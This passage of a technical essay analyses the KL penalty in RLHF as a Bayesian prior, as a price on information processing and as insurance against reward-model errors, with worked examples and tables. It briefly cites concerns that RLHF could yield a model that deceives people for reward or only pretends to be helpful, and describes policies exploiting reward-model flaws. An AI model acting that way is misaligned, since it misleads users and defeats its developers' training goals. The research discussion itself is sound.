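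Most preference rewards come from comparisons instead, which makes them harder to interpret as evidence. Suppose a labeler preferred the response to a rival with a reward of 7. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A, B and C would win such a comparison 0.09%, 0.25% and 0.67% of the time. These chances are almost exactly proportional to the exponentials of their rewards, so the tilted distribution at β = 1 is nearly the posterior after one such win. But no labeler made that comparison, and at β = 0.05 this interpretation would require 20 independent wins.

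The optimality variable has a similar problem because no one observes it. Levine points out that the case O = 0 plays no part in the calculation and that removing the variable gives the same result. Real evidence could have turned out differently. If a labeler might approve or reject a response, the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. Preference training always conditions on success, so it has no second posterior to average with the first.

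According to *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026), the Bayesian description is literally true only if a single joint probability distribution covers both the behaviour and the signal, with the signal as a real random variable. The update to each response's log probability must then equal the pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more probable the response becomes once the signal is known. Ortega treats this as an additional modelling assumption. In general, a KL penalty produces an update that is only "posterior-like".

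The division between prior and evidence depends partly on how the objective is written. Levine uses a uniform prior for simplicity and notes that any other prior can be moved into the reward, as the reference term is when the penalty is split into an entropy bonus and β log π0. The formula alone therefore can't establish that the reference represents knowledge and the reward represents evidence. That interpretation has to be justified by where the reference and the reward came from.

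A more practical objection concerns uncertain rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each response with a probability distribution over scores, then apply Bayes' rule with the optimality variable. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is

μ + σ²/(2β)

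Uncertainty therefore raises the reward. At β = 0.2, a response whose score has a standard deviation of 1 gets a bonus of 2.5, more than the whole reward gap between A and C. As in the example of the risky action, a response that might be excellent is a likely explanation of success, even if it might also be terrible. Developers who worry about errors in the reward model want uncertainty to lower the reward instead. Ordinary RLHF avoids the bonus because it uses a single estimated score, but applying Bayes' rule under this definition of O would include it. I think this is a bigger problem for the literal reading than the arbitrary scale of rewards, because following that reading would make reward hacking worse.

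Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, makes the more modest claim that the tilted distribution is a generalized, or Gibbs, posterior, in which exp(r/β) is a pseudo-likelihood, a score used in place of a real probability. This keeps the prior and the form of the update without requiring that O was observed. But it loses the strongest part of the argument, because Bayes' rule no longer determines how much a given reward should change the policy.

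### Belief or habit

A prior should represent a belief about something, and a pretrained model's probabilities estimate which texts occur, not which are good. If A is a popular misconception, 90% may accurately predict what people write but be a poor guide to what the model should answer. At β = 1, the posterior still gives A a probability of 74%.

Treating the penalty as a prior is more coherent if the prior is a belief about the world's text. The posterior is then a prediction of what a text would be like, given that it meets some standard. Hubinger and colleagues develop this idea for models that predict the world well. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictive model that conditions the pretrained distribution in a particular way. They fear that RLHF could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward and may deceive people to get it. They consider the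 hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and think a KL penalty would help make it true if the theoretical result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice.

Even then, a reward may not determine which condition the model adopts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a model to be helpful, which might lead it to generate text conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI" or on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". The two resulting models could earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere.

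The reference in RLHF is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues see this fine-tuning as largely continuous with pretraining, but they are concerned about data that the model generated or that someone selected for a quality other than being representative of the world. A model trained on such data no longer predicts any real source of text. Its preference for a certain opening or tone is closer to a habit than a belief, and the penalty discourages changes to habits and beliefs equally.

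Korbak views the stages of training as a series of updates in which "today's posterior" becomes "tomorrow's prior". This holds mathematically for an ideal policy, because successive reweightings multiply. But in Bayesian updating, each new update requires new evidence. If developers train at β = 1, make the result the new reference, and train again at the same β on the same reward, they get the tilted distribution for β = 0.5. A's probability falls from 74% to 43%, even though no one has learned anything new.

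Korbak also defends the reference on safety grounds. Developers can never be sure they have the right reward, and human text contains a lot of information about what people want. Staying close to that text may also keep a model's reasoning understandable. This is a good reason to keep the penalty even if the reference doesn't represent a belief about which responses are good, but it depends on the reward being unreliable, so it is much the same as the insurance reading.

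### Tuning, clipping and limited networks

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines how strong the evidence is. In RLHF, developers usually choose β by trying several values. Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted it during training. According to the RLHF Book, they set a target KL divergence, and a controller raised β when the divergence was too high and lowered it when it was too low, by at most 2% per update. This reverses the Bayesian order, because the developers decide how far the policy should move and then set the strength of the evidence to match. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such choices. The result is still a tilted distribution, but calling it a posterior requires an independent reason for the value of β, such as a reward calibrated as a log probability.

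Another objection is that the explicit penalty may be unnecessary. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, already limits how far the policy can move in each update. If training changes the model only slightly, well-tuned PPO can probably do without the penalty. The Bayesian reply is that clipping updates and stopping early are implicit KL penalties, so training with them still updates a prior.

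For idealized updates, this reply is correct. Suppose each update solves a small penalized problem, with the previous policy as the reference and a coefficient of 10. Each update then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/10) and renormalizes them. After 20 updates, the policy is the tilted distribution for β = 10/20 = 0.5, so the number of updates now determines the effective coefficient. But the reference moves with the policy. If training continues, the evidence accumulates until the policy always answers C, whereas a fixed reference sets a definite end point. Real clipping also differs from a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result carries over to implicit penalties, but suspect the distinction may matter little in practice.

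A network may also be unable to represent the posterior, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Maximizing J is still equivalent to approaching the posterior, but the network then learns only an approximation, whose character depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two styles of answer, and the network can represent either style well but can combine them only by also producing a lot of nonsense. Reverse KL favours a policy that uses a single style, for which the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Forward KL favours covering both styles, because it is infinite for a policy that leaves one out. Fan shows that fine-tuning on samples from the reference, weighted by exp(r/β), minimizes forward KL from the same posterior, so it can produce a different model from maximizing J even with the same prior and evidence.

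Korbak distinguishes the claim that RLHF is conditioning "in the limit", which has been shown mathematically, from the stronger hypothesis that trained models behave like conditioned ones. That hypothesis is about what networks learn, and Hubinger and colleagues note that mode collapse is some evidence against it.

### A reference worth keeping

On the Bayesian reading, developers should choose the reference for the information it encodes, so it need not be the model that training starts from. The fine-tuned model is the better prior if supervised fine-tuning has added useful information about good answers. If fine-tuning has mainly taught a narrow style, an earlier version may be better, even though the policy would then start with a nonzero penalty.

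The penalty should also stay in place until training ends, however long the run, because applying the same reward repeatedly adds no new evidence. Even a checker that makes no mistakes justifies a very small β rather than zero. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's probability of giving a wrong answer also approaches zero, but the correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference. At exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, so the objective no longer uses the reference's information about them.

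## The penalty as a price on information processing

Bayes' rule fixes β only when the reward is a calibrated log probability, and most rewards aren't. Research on bounded rationality treats β as a price instead. A decision-maker has a default behaviour that needs no thought, and each nat of departure from it takes effort worth β units of reward. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope fleeing a predator. If the antelope compared every path, the predator would probably eat it before it finished, so it does better to pick a fairly good path quickly than to search for the perfect one.

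### The cost axioms

Ortega and Braun describe deliberation as a series of steps that narrow down the possibilities. The decision-maker starts with a set of possibilities B and moves to the part of B that also lies in A, at a cost ρ(A|B). They assume three things about this cost:

1. It is a real number that depends only on p(A|B), the probability of A given B.
2. It is additive, so narrowing in two steps costs as much in total as narrowing in one.
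3. It is monotonic, so a less probable result costs more.

Only one formula satisfies these axioms. If two successive steps have probabilities p and q, the combined step has probability pq, so the cost function f must obey f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only functions that do this and also rise as the probability falls are negative multiples of the logarithm:

ρ(A|B) = −β log p(A|B)

In the example with responses A, B and C, the penalty for going straight to C is β · log(1/0.01), or 4.6β. A decision-maker could also rule out A first, leaving B and C, which together had a probability of 10%, and then rule out B, leaving C, which had 10% of that. The penalty for each step is 2.3β, so the total is the same.

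The thermodynamics in the title provides a physical analogy for the penalty. Pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p and reduces the uncertainty about where the molecule is. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also reduces uncertainty, but the energy needed per unit of information is different for each. For the gas at room temperature, 4.6 nats correspond to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is negligible compared with the energy a computer chip uses for one multiplication. The analogy makes a logarithmic penalty plausible, but developers can't use it to choose β.

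A decision-maker with limited resources usually changes its choice probabilities from π0 to π without becoming certain of one choice. The cost of this change is β times the KL divergence. Subtracting it from the expected utility gives an objective that Ortega and Braun call a free energy difference, after the corresponding quantity in physics. When the utility is the reward, this objective is J.

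A decision-maker with no resources (β very large) chooses actions according to the prior, and one with unlimited resources (β near 0) always takes the best action. When several actions tie for best, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the limit as β approaches 0 as a uniform choice among them, which is correct only if the prior gives them equal probability.

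The notation differs between these papers. In the 2012 paper, β is the inverse of the coefficient in J, so the theorem has −(1/β) log p, and a large β means plentiful resources and a weak penalty. In the 2015 paper, the same inverse is written α. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011), α multiplies the KL divergence directly, as β does here.

### Effort in control theory

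The penalty originated in control theory, where it is a cost of acting rather than of deciding. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates this with a fair coin. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing, and a controller can bias the coin at an added cost equal to the KL divergence from a fair one. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, while forcing tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69. The best bias leaves a 27% chance of heads, at a total cost of 0.38.

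Suppose random noise of variance σ² pushes a physical object around and a controller adds a push of size u. The KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled motion is then u²/(2σ²) per unit of time, so doubling the push quadruples the penalty. Engineers have long used quadratic penalties like this for energy. Kappen and colleagues showed that path integral control, an earlier method for such problems, is a limiting case of KL control.

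Path integral control takes its name from a sum over possible paths. Kappen (2008) showed in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* that, because the central equation is linear here too, one can simulate the system forwards without any control and weight each path by the exponential of its negative cost, rather than work backwards from the goal. Ziegler and colleagues did much the same when they estimated their optimum by reweighting samples from the reference policy. In Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, the noise acts like a temperature, and the best strategy changes qualitatively at a critical noise level.

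Todorov also points out that the optimal cost is lower in states with several routes to the goal. The corresponding quantity in J is β log Z. It is higher for a prompt with many good responses than for a prompt with only one, when that one has the same reward and the reference rarely gives it.

In all these problems the penalty clearly represents energy use, because a harder push uses more energy. A language model uses no more energy to write C than to write A, so the penalty must represent something else.

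### The price in samples

Ortega and colleagues suggest that the price is for search. Their decision-maker draws candidates at random from the prior and takes the first one that is good enough, where "good enough" is itself partly a matter of chance. This is the rejection sampling that produced the posterior in the Bayesian reading. If r_max is the highest possible reward, the average number of tries is

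E[N] = exp(r_max/β) / Z

At β = 0.5, the numerator is e⁴, or 54.6, and Z is 2.11, so it takes about 26 tries to get one response. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, note that this number is never less than exp(KL), so the KL divergence is a lower bound on its logarithm. The bound can be quite loose:

| β | KL(π*‖π0), nats | exp(KL) | Average tries |
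|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 4.22 | 68 | 94 |
| near 0 | 4.61 | 100 | 100 |

The number of tries equals the largest factor by which the tilted distribution raises any response's probability. At β = 0.5, C goes from 1% to 26%, a factor of 26. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors for all responses, including A, which becomes less likely. It equals the logarithm of the number of tries only when every response the policy still gives has gone up by the same factor, as when only C is left.

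The gap between them also has a meaning. The logarithm of 25.9 tries is 3.25, of which 0.92 is the KL divergence. The other 2.34 is the average amount by which the accepted responses fall short of the top reward, 1.17, divided by β. Rearranging gives

J(π*) = r_max − β log E[N]

For β = 0.5, this is 2 − 0.5 × 3.25, or 0.37, the same optimum as before. The best value of the penalized objective is therefore the highest reward minus β times the amount of search, which is probably the clearest sense in which β is a price.

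This kind of search also suits text because the number of tries doesn't depend on the number of options. If C were a thousand phrasings, each with a reference probability of 0.001% and the same reward, the search would still take 26 tries. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options and found that the effort depended on the coefficient and on how the rewards were distributed. The decision-maker can also check candidates in parallel, since accepting one doesn't require comparing it with the rest.

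But the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, while a computer has to perform every try. Suppose each try reduces the reward by 0.02. The best rule is then to accept B or C and always reject A. This takes 10 tries on average and yields a net reward of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, whereas waiting for C takes 100 tries on average and yields a net reward of 0. The resulting policy produces B with probability 90% and C with probability 10%. This is not a tilted distribution for any β, so J is the wrong objective when each sample reduces the reward by a constant amount.

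A logarithmic cost makes more sense when a search can proceed in stages. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, compare checking a list item by item with repeatedly halving a sorted list, which takes only about log₂ n steps for n items. They conclude that the cost of a decision depends on the process, and they allow any cost function that rises as uncertainty falls. They find evidence that KL divergence describes the minimum cost, which remains however the decision is divided into steps. On that view, the second axiom holds for an ideal searcher, and real searchers have higher costs.

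KL divergence also ignores how similar two responses are. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) examines experimental data in which people repeatedly chose how many of 40 tokens to give to a common pool. Most people changed their expected contribution by less than five tokens from one round to the next. KL divergence can't represent this reluctance to make big changes, because it treats a move from 10 tokens to 11 the same as a move from 10 to 40 if the prior gives 11 and 40 the same probability. It was also infinite whenever someone chose a number with zero prior probability. The paper proposes a distance that accounts for how far probability has to move. In text, replacing "ten" with "10" throughout could add many nats to the divergence if numerals are rare under the reference policy, although the content stays the same.

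### Best-of-N sampling

Developers do sometimes pay for search with every response. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The literature has long given the KL divergence of this procedure from the reference as

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 3.17 nats for N = 64. The formula follows from ranking the responses by reward. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), because all the others have to score lower. The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under this density, and since log u averages −1/N, the formula follows.

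This derivation assumes that the N samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, where any exact wording is very improbable, and poor for short answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound differently and adds one for forward KL, N − 1 − log N. This second bound is large, 58.8 nats for N = 64, because the procedure almost never returns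 the reference's worst responses.

For A, B and C, best-of-64 gives C 47% of the time and B 52%, with an average reward of 1.47. The divergence is 2.75 nats instead of 3.17. The tilted distribution with the same divergence, at a β of about 0.315, has an average reward of 1.55. No policy can have a higher average reward at that divergence, but the difference from best-of-64 is small. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N gave more improvement at a given divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This is possible because trained policies don't fully reach the tilted distribution.

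Best-of-N fits the price reading well. For large N, the formula is close to log N − 1, so the number of samples is about e times exp(KL), and each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. With N = 64, the procedure must generate 64 responses every time a user asks a question. However, Beirami and colleagues also mention recent work on distilling best-of-N, which trains a model to produce in one try what the procedure would have selected. If the distillation is perfect, the new model has the same distribution over responses and the same KL divergence, but it generates only one response per question.

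### One default for many prompts

The prior so far has been given. A decision-maker who faces many situations can also ask which default would keep the average cost lowest. Suppose the default is a single distribution q over responses, the same for every prompt. For any policy, the average divergence splits into two parts:

average of KL(π(·|x)‖q) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄‖q)

Here π̄ is the policy's average behaviour over all prompts, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information between prompts and responses, which measures how much a response depends on its prompt. Only the second part involves q, and it is zero when q equals π̄. The best default is therefore the policy's own average behaviour, which leaves only the mutual information as the penalty.

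For example, suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of all prompts and "no" for the other half, and the policy always answers correctly. If the default gives each answer a 50% probability, the policy's average KL divergence from it is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the default gives "yes" a 90% probability, the average rises to 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 comes from the default not matching the even split of answers. A policy that ignored the prompt and guessed at random would have zero divergence from the 50% default.

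Maximizing reward minus β times the mutual information is a problem in rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of lossy compression. Storing an image in fewer bits makes the copy less faithful, and the theory gives the least possible distortion for each number of bits. For a decision-maker, the situation corresponds to the original image, the action to the copy, and the loss of reward to the distortion. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, the economist Christopher Sims introduced this connection under the name rational inattention.

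Grau-Moya and Braun simulated a decision-maker that learns its default in this way. It used rejection sampling to choose among ten actions in five environments. After each choice, it shifted its default slightly toward the action taken, and it needed fewer tries as the default improved. With few resources, the default settled on the handful of actions that were good on average, while with more resources it spread over all the actions that were best in some environment.

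Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply the same idea to language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper replaces the fixed reference with a prior that can itself be optimized, and shows that several DPO variants differ only in their choice of prior.

The mutual-information result doesn't describe ordinary RLHF, though, because the reference there already depends on the prompt. A single distribution over responses to every question would be useless as a default for a chatbot. If developers optimized a separate default for each prompt, the penalty would disappear, because the best default for a prompt is the policy's own distribution over responses to it. Both could then move to C with zero divergence. The penalty has an effect in these models only because one default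 has to serve many situations. In RLHF, it has an effect because developers keep the reference fixed, which rate–distortion theory doesn't justify.

### Who pays

If the KL penalty is a price on information processing, it isn't obvious who pays it. A trained model has the same layers and vocabulary as its reference, so it does the same computation for each token whether it is 0 or 50 nats away, and going back to the old parameters would save nothing. A long chain of reasoning does take more computation than a short answer, but a reference that would have written the same chain uses just as much at a divergence of zero. The penalty also adds computation during training, because the reference model has to score every response.

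One reply is that the search takes place in training and the parameters store its result. This is true to some extent, since the model has to sample good responses before it can learn to prefer them. It can even explain the logarithm. Finding a one-in-a-billion response by sampling from the reference would take about a billion tries. If partial progress earns reward, training could instead raise the probability tenfold in each of nine stages, with perhaps ten tries per stage. That would take about 90 tries, and the number would grow in proportion to the nats. Without partial rewards there are no such stages, and the number of tries is again exponential in the nats.

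But developers pay for training once, while J subtracts β per nat for every response. If the cost of the search were the reason for the penalty, they should divide that cost by the number of responses the model will ever give, which would make β practically zero for a popular product. The divergence also doesn't measure how much computation a training run used, because it depends only on where the policy ends up. A run can even use a great deal of computation to reduce the divergence, as the second stage of the Skywork training did when the policy returned to its reference. The stored-search reply explains why large departures can be hard to learn, but it gives no reason to penalize a departure the model has already learned.

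Ortega and colleagues instead describe a decision-maker that simply tries to maximize utility until something interrupts it. They reject the idea that it weighs the resources its own thinking uses, because that calculation would use resources too, and so on without end. To an outside observer, the unfinished choice looks like the optimum of a different objective, utility minus a penalty. This describes training without a penalty quite well. For example, under the idealized updates of the Bayesian reading, a run that stops after 20 steps has the tilted distribution for β = 0.5, as if it had been trained with a penalty.

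This still holds as a description despite the objection, but it can't justify adding a penalty on purpose. Developers who include β · KL in the objective make even a finished run look like an interrupted one, and they need a reason to want that. Ortega and colleagues note that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. So if a policy acts as if information processing had a price, that is weak evidence that it does.

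The remaining possibility is that the scarce resource is information from the reward. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, which uses rate–distortion theory, an agent that tolerates larger errors needs fewer bits from its environment to learn what to do. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) applies the idea to learning from data. The "situation" is now the whole training sample, the "action" is the learner's output, and the mutual information between them measures how much the output depends on that sample. More dependence allows a better fit, but it also makes the output reflect accidental features of the sample that don't hold in general.

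The equation for the average divergence makes this precise for RLHF if x stands for the preference dataset instead of the prompt. The policy's divergence from the reference, averaged over the datasets that developers might have collected, is at least the mutual information between the dataset and a response. The KL penalty thus limits how much any one response can depend on which comparisons the labelers happened to make. The penalty overcounts this dependence because it also includes changes that would follow from any dataset. For example, if all labelers prefer polite answers, a shift toward politeness adds to the divergence but not to the mutual information.

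This version plausibly identifies who bears the burden, since developers pay for comparisons and users live with the consequences when a policy has learned the quirks of a few labelers. It holds up better than the claim about computation. But if the reward were free of error, there would be no reason to limit how much the policy learned from it. Ortega calls the information cost "the price of insurance", and also derives it as protection against an adversary who changes the losses.

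## The penalty as insurance against reward errors

Insurance replaces the risk of a large loss with a smaller, certain cost. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) showed that the KL penalty can be understood as insurance against an imagined opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. The paper proved that the tilted distribution is the best policy against this opponent. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) worked out exactly which changes the opponent can make. Both papers write β for what is 1/β here.

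### The opponent's limit

Let Δr(y) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of response y, so a negative Δr raises the reward. If the opponent stands for errors in a reward model, Δr is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The opponent may choose any Δr for which

Σ π0(y) · exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1

The sum is 1 when the opponent changes no rewards, so the opponent can't lower one reward without raising another. In the example of A, B and C with β = 0.5, lowering the reward of C by 1 adds 0.064 to the sum. The opponent can offset this by raising the reward of A by only 0.04, because A is 90 times as common as C under the reference. The opponent can therefore lower the reward of a rare response a lot by raising the reward of a common one slightly.

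For every policy, the worst average reward that the opponent can cause is the penalized objective J:

min over permitted Δr of E[r − Δr] = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

### Deriving the limit

The proof uses convex duality, which describes an upward-bending curve by its tangent lines. Every tangent lies on or below the curve and touches it at one point, so the curve's height at any point equals that of the highest tangent there.

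Take a single response with probability p under the policy and q under the reference, and consider the curve

f(p) = β · [p log(p/q) − p + q]

Adding this up over all responses gives β · KL(π‖π0), because the probabilities p and q each add up to 1 and cancel. The slope of the curve at p is β log(p/q). A tangent with slope Δ touches the curve at q · exp(Δ/β), and its height at p is

Δ · p − β · q · [exp(Δ/β) − 1]

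The highest tangent at p therefore gives f(p). Choosing a slope Δr(y) for each response and adding up gives

β · KL(π‖π0) = max over Δr of { E[Δr] − β · [Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) − 1] }

Subtracting both sides from the average reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

J(π) = min over Δr of { E[r − Δr] + β · [Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) − 1] }

This is essentially the game Ortega and Lee describe. The first term is the policy's average reward after the opponent's changes. The second term penalizes the opponent for cutting rewards, and it grows exponentially with the size of the cuts.

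Brekelmans and colleagues replace the fee with a limit. The highest tangent is the one that touches the curve at the policy's own probability, so the opponent's best choice is

Δr(y) = β · log[π(y)/π0(y)]

With this choice, the sum in the fee is Σ π0(y) · π(y)/π0(y) = 1, so the fee is zero. Every other choice within the limit has a fee of zero or less, so its average E[r − Δr] is at least J, which proves the claim. The corrected reward that training programs compute can therefore also be read as the reward that remains after the worst permitted change.

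### Indifference

Under the tilted distribution, every response has the same corrected reward, so the opponent's best choice leaves each of them worth β log Z. At β = 0.5, this gives:

| Response | Reward | Probability under π0 | Probability under π* | Worst-case change | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | +0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.63 | 0.37 |

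Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The policy can't gain by favouring a different response, because all three are now worth the same. The opponent has already made the average as low as the limit allows.

The opponent can do much more damage to a policy that always answers C. It can raise the rewards of A and B without limit, since the policy never gives those responses, and doing so lets it lower the reward of C by almost 2.30. J for this policy is therefore about −0.30. Spreading probability over several responses protects a policy because it then benefits when the opponent raises the reward of any of them.

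Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, observed similar protection against changes in the environment rather than the reward. They trained policies to push an object to a goal, then added an obstacle. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, but a policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it.

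### What the guarantee covers

If a reward model's error is within the limit, every policy π, including one from an unfinished training run, has an average true reward of at least J(π). This guarantee doesn't cover errors outside the limit. If the sum is S > 1, the policy proportional to π0 · exp(Δr/β) has an average true reward β log S below its J. Some other policies may still do well under that error, but Ortega warns that the loss "could be arbitrarily bad".

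An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can illustrate both cases. Three outputs have reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score that favours the third output. If the spurious score is 1 for the third output and 0 for the others, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This error is within the limit when β is above about 0.062:

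| β | Within the limit? | Guaranteed quality (J) | Actual quality | Share of third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.02 | no | 0.56 | 0.47 | 86% |

The reference has an average quality of 0.74, so training improves the policy at β = 0.1 and damages it at β = 0.02.

The guarantee also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 0.36 to every proxy reward would leave the ideal policy unchanged, but at β = 0.1 it would raise J to 0.85, which is more than the policy's actual quality. The error would then be outside the limit. Since comparisons don't determine this constant, a more useful bound is one that allows any error and subtracts a correction:

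average true reward ≥ J(π) − β · log Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β)

Suppose a reward model overrates a group of responses that make up 2% of the reference's output and scores everything else correctly. At β = 0.2, the correction to the guarantee is 0.27 if the overestimate is 1, 1.22 if it is 2, and 2.22 if it is 3. The penalty offsets roughly the first 0.78 of the overestimate, which is β · log(1/0.02), and any further overestimate lowers the guarantee by the same amount. For some heavy-tailed errors, the correction is infinite and no guarantee remains.

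The guarantee can hold even when training lowers the average true reward. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 2, so the proxy badly underrates A. This error is within the limit at β = 0.5, and the tilted distribution has an average true reward of 2.11, which is far above the guaranteed 0.37 but below the reference's 2.81.

### How β sets the size of the set

The permitted errors grow in proportion to β, so doubling β lets the opponent make any previously permitted change twice as large. The opponent can lower the reward of any single response y by at most β · log(1/π0(y)), which is 4.6β for C but only about 0.1β for A.

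| β | Upper limit on any cut to C | Cut to C against the ideal policy | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

A smaller β gives a higher worst-case reward, but that worst case assumes smaller reward errors. If developers train at β = 0.2 and the errors are as large as the set for β = 0.5 allows, their policy's worst-case reward is −0.17, compared with 0.11 for the reference policy. In simulations of a simple choice task, Ortega found that losses rise particularly fast when the opponent is stronger than the one the decision-maker prepared for.

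Brekelmans and colleagues found that an entropy bonus, treated as a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, also protects against reward errors, and that a stronger penalty gives more protection. Eysenbach and Levine had concluded that a stronger bonus could make a policy less robust. They had also derived a limit that leaves out the reference probabilities, so the sum of exp(Δr/β) must be at most 1. For three responses, an unchanged reward gives a sum of 3, which puts the original reward outside the set. Brekelmans and colleagues traced both results to a missing constant, and their treatment puts the original reward back in the set.

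### Comparison with real reward errors

The opponent makes its largest cuts to responses that have become much more likely than under the reference. Real reward models also tend to be least reliable on these responses, because they usually learn from comparisons of the starting model's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to this mismatch between the responses the reward model learned from and those the policy now gives. Its method corrects the reward model for the mismatch during training and reaches a higher final reward without new comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-scoring responses, which the opponent also cuts most when the policy is optimal.

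The sizes of the errors match less well. If a reward model learned about each response separately, its typical error on a response would be proportional to one over the square root of that response's reference probability. A response 100 times rarer than C would have ten times the error, but the largest cut the limit allows would only double, from 4.6β to 9.2β.

Reward models generalize, so their errors often affect every response that shares a feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The penalty would offset an overestimate of about 3.9β if 2% of the reference's responses contained an apology, but only about 1.2β if 30% did.

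In the worst case, all responses are equally good, so the reward model's ranking would contain no information. Few developers would train on a reward model they believed to be that bad, and a penalty strong enough to protect against it may prevent real improvements.

Hahami and colleagues therefore describe the likely errors more directly, by considering an opponent who exploits the reward model's uncertainty. If the possible scores of a response form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). Bayes' rule added the same term instead of subtracting it. The β here can differ from the β in J. The reduction depends on the score's uncertainty, so a common response can lose reward and a rare one can keep its full score. The KL penalty doesn't measure uncertainty and uses rarity under the reference as a rough substitute. That can be an advantage when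 the uncertainty estimate is wrong. For example, if developers measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models and all of them overrate apologies, σ is small and the correction does little, while the KL penalty still applies.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, limit the total absolute error over all responses to a prompt. They also change the goal to minimizing regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same error. This addresses the case in which a policy meets its guarantee but does worse than the reference. Their method reached a peak score of 1.43 from a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for true quality, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for a method that maximized the worst-case reward. The result is evidence that maximizing the worst-case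 reward can be too cautious, although their set of errors differs from the one behind the KL penalty.

### A restatement with different advice

Interpreting the KL penalty as insurance against reward errors is mathematically equivalent to interpreting it as a penalty on information, so no experiment on the ideal policy could distinguish the two. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy's average reward exceeds its J by 0.46. This gap is both the penalty for diverging from the reference policy by 0.92 nats and the average reward the policy would lose under the worst permitted error.

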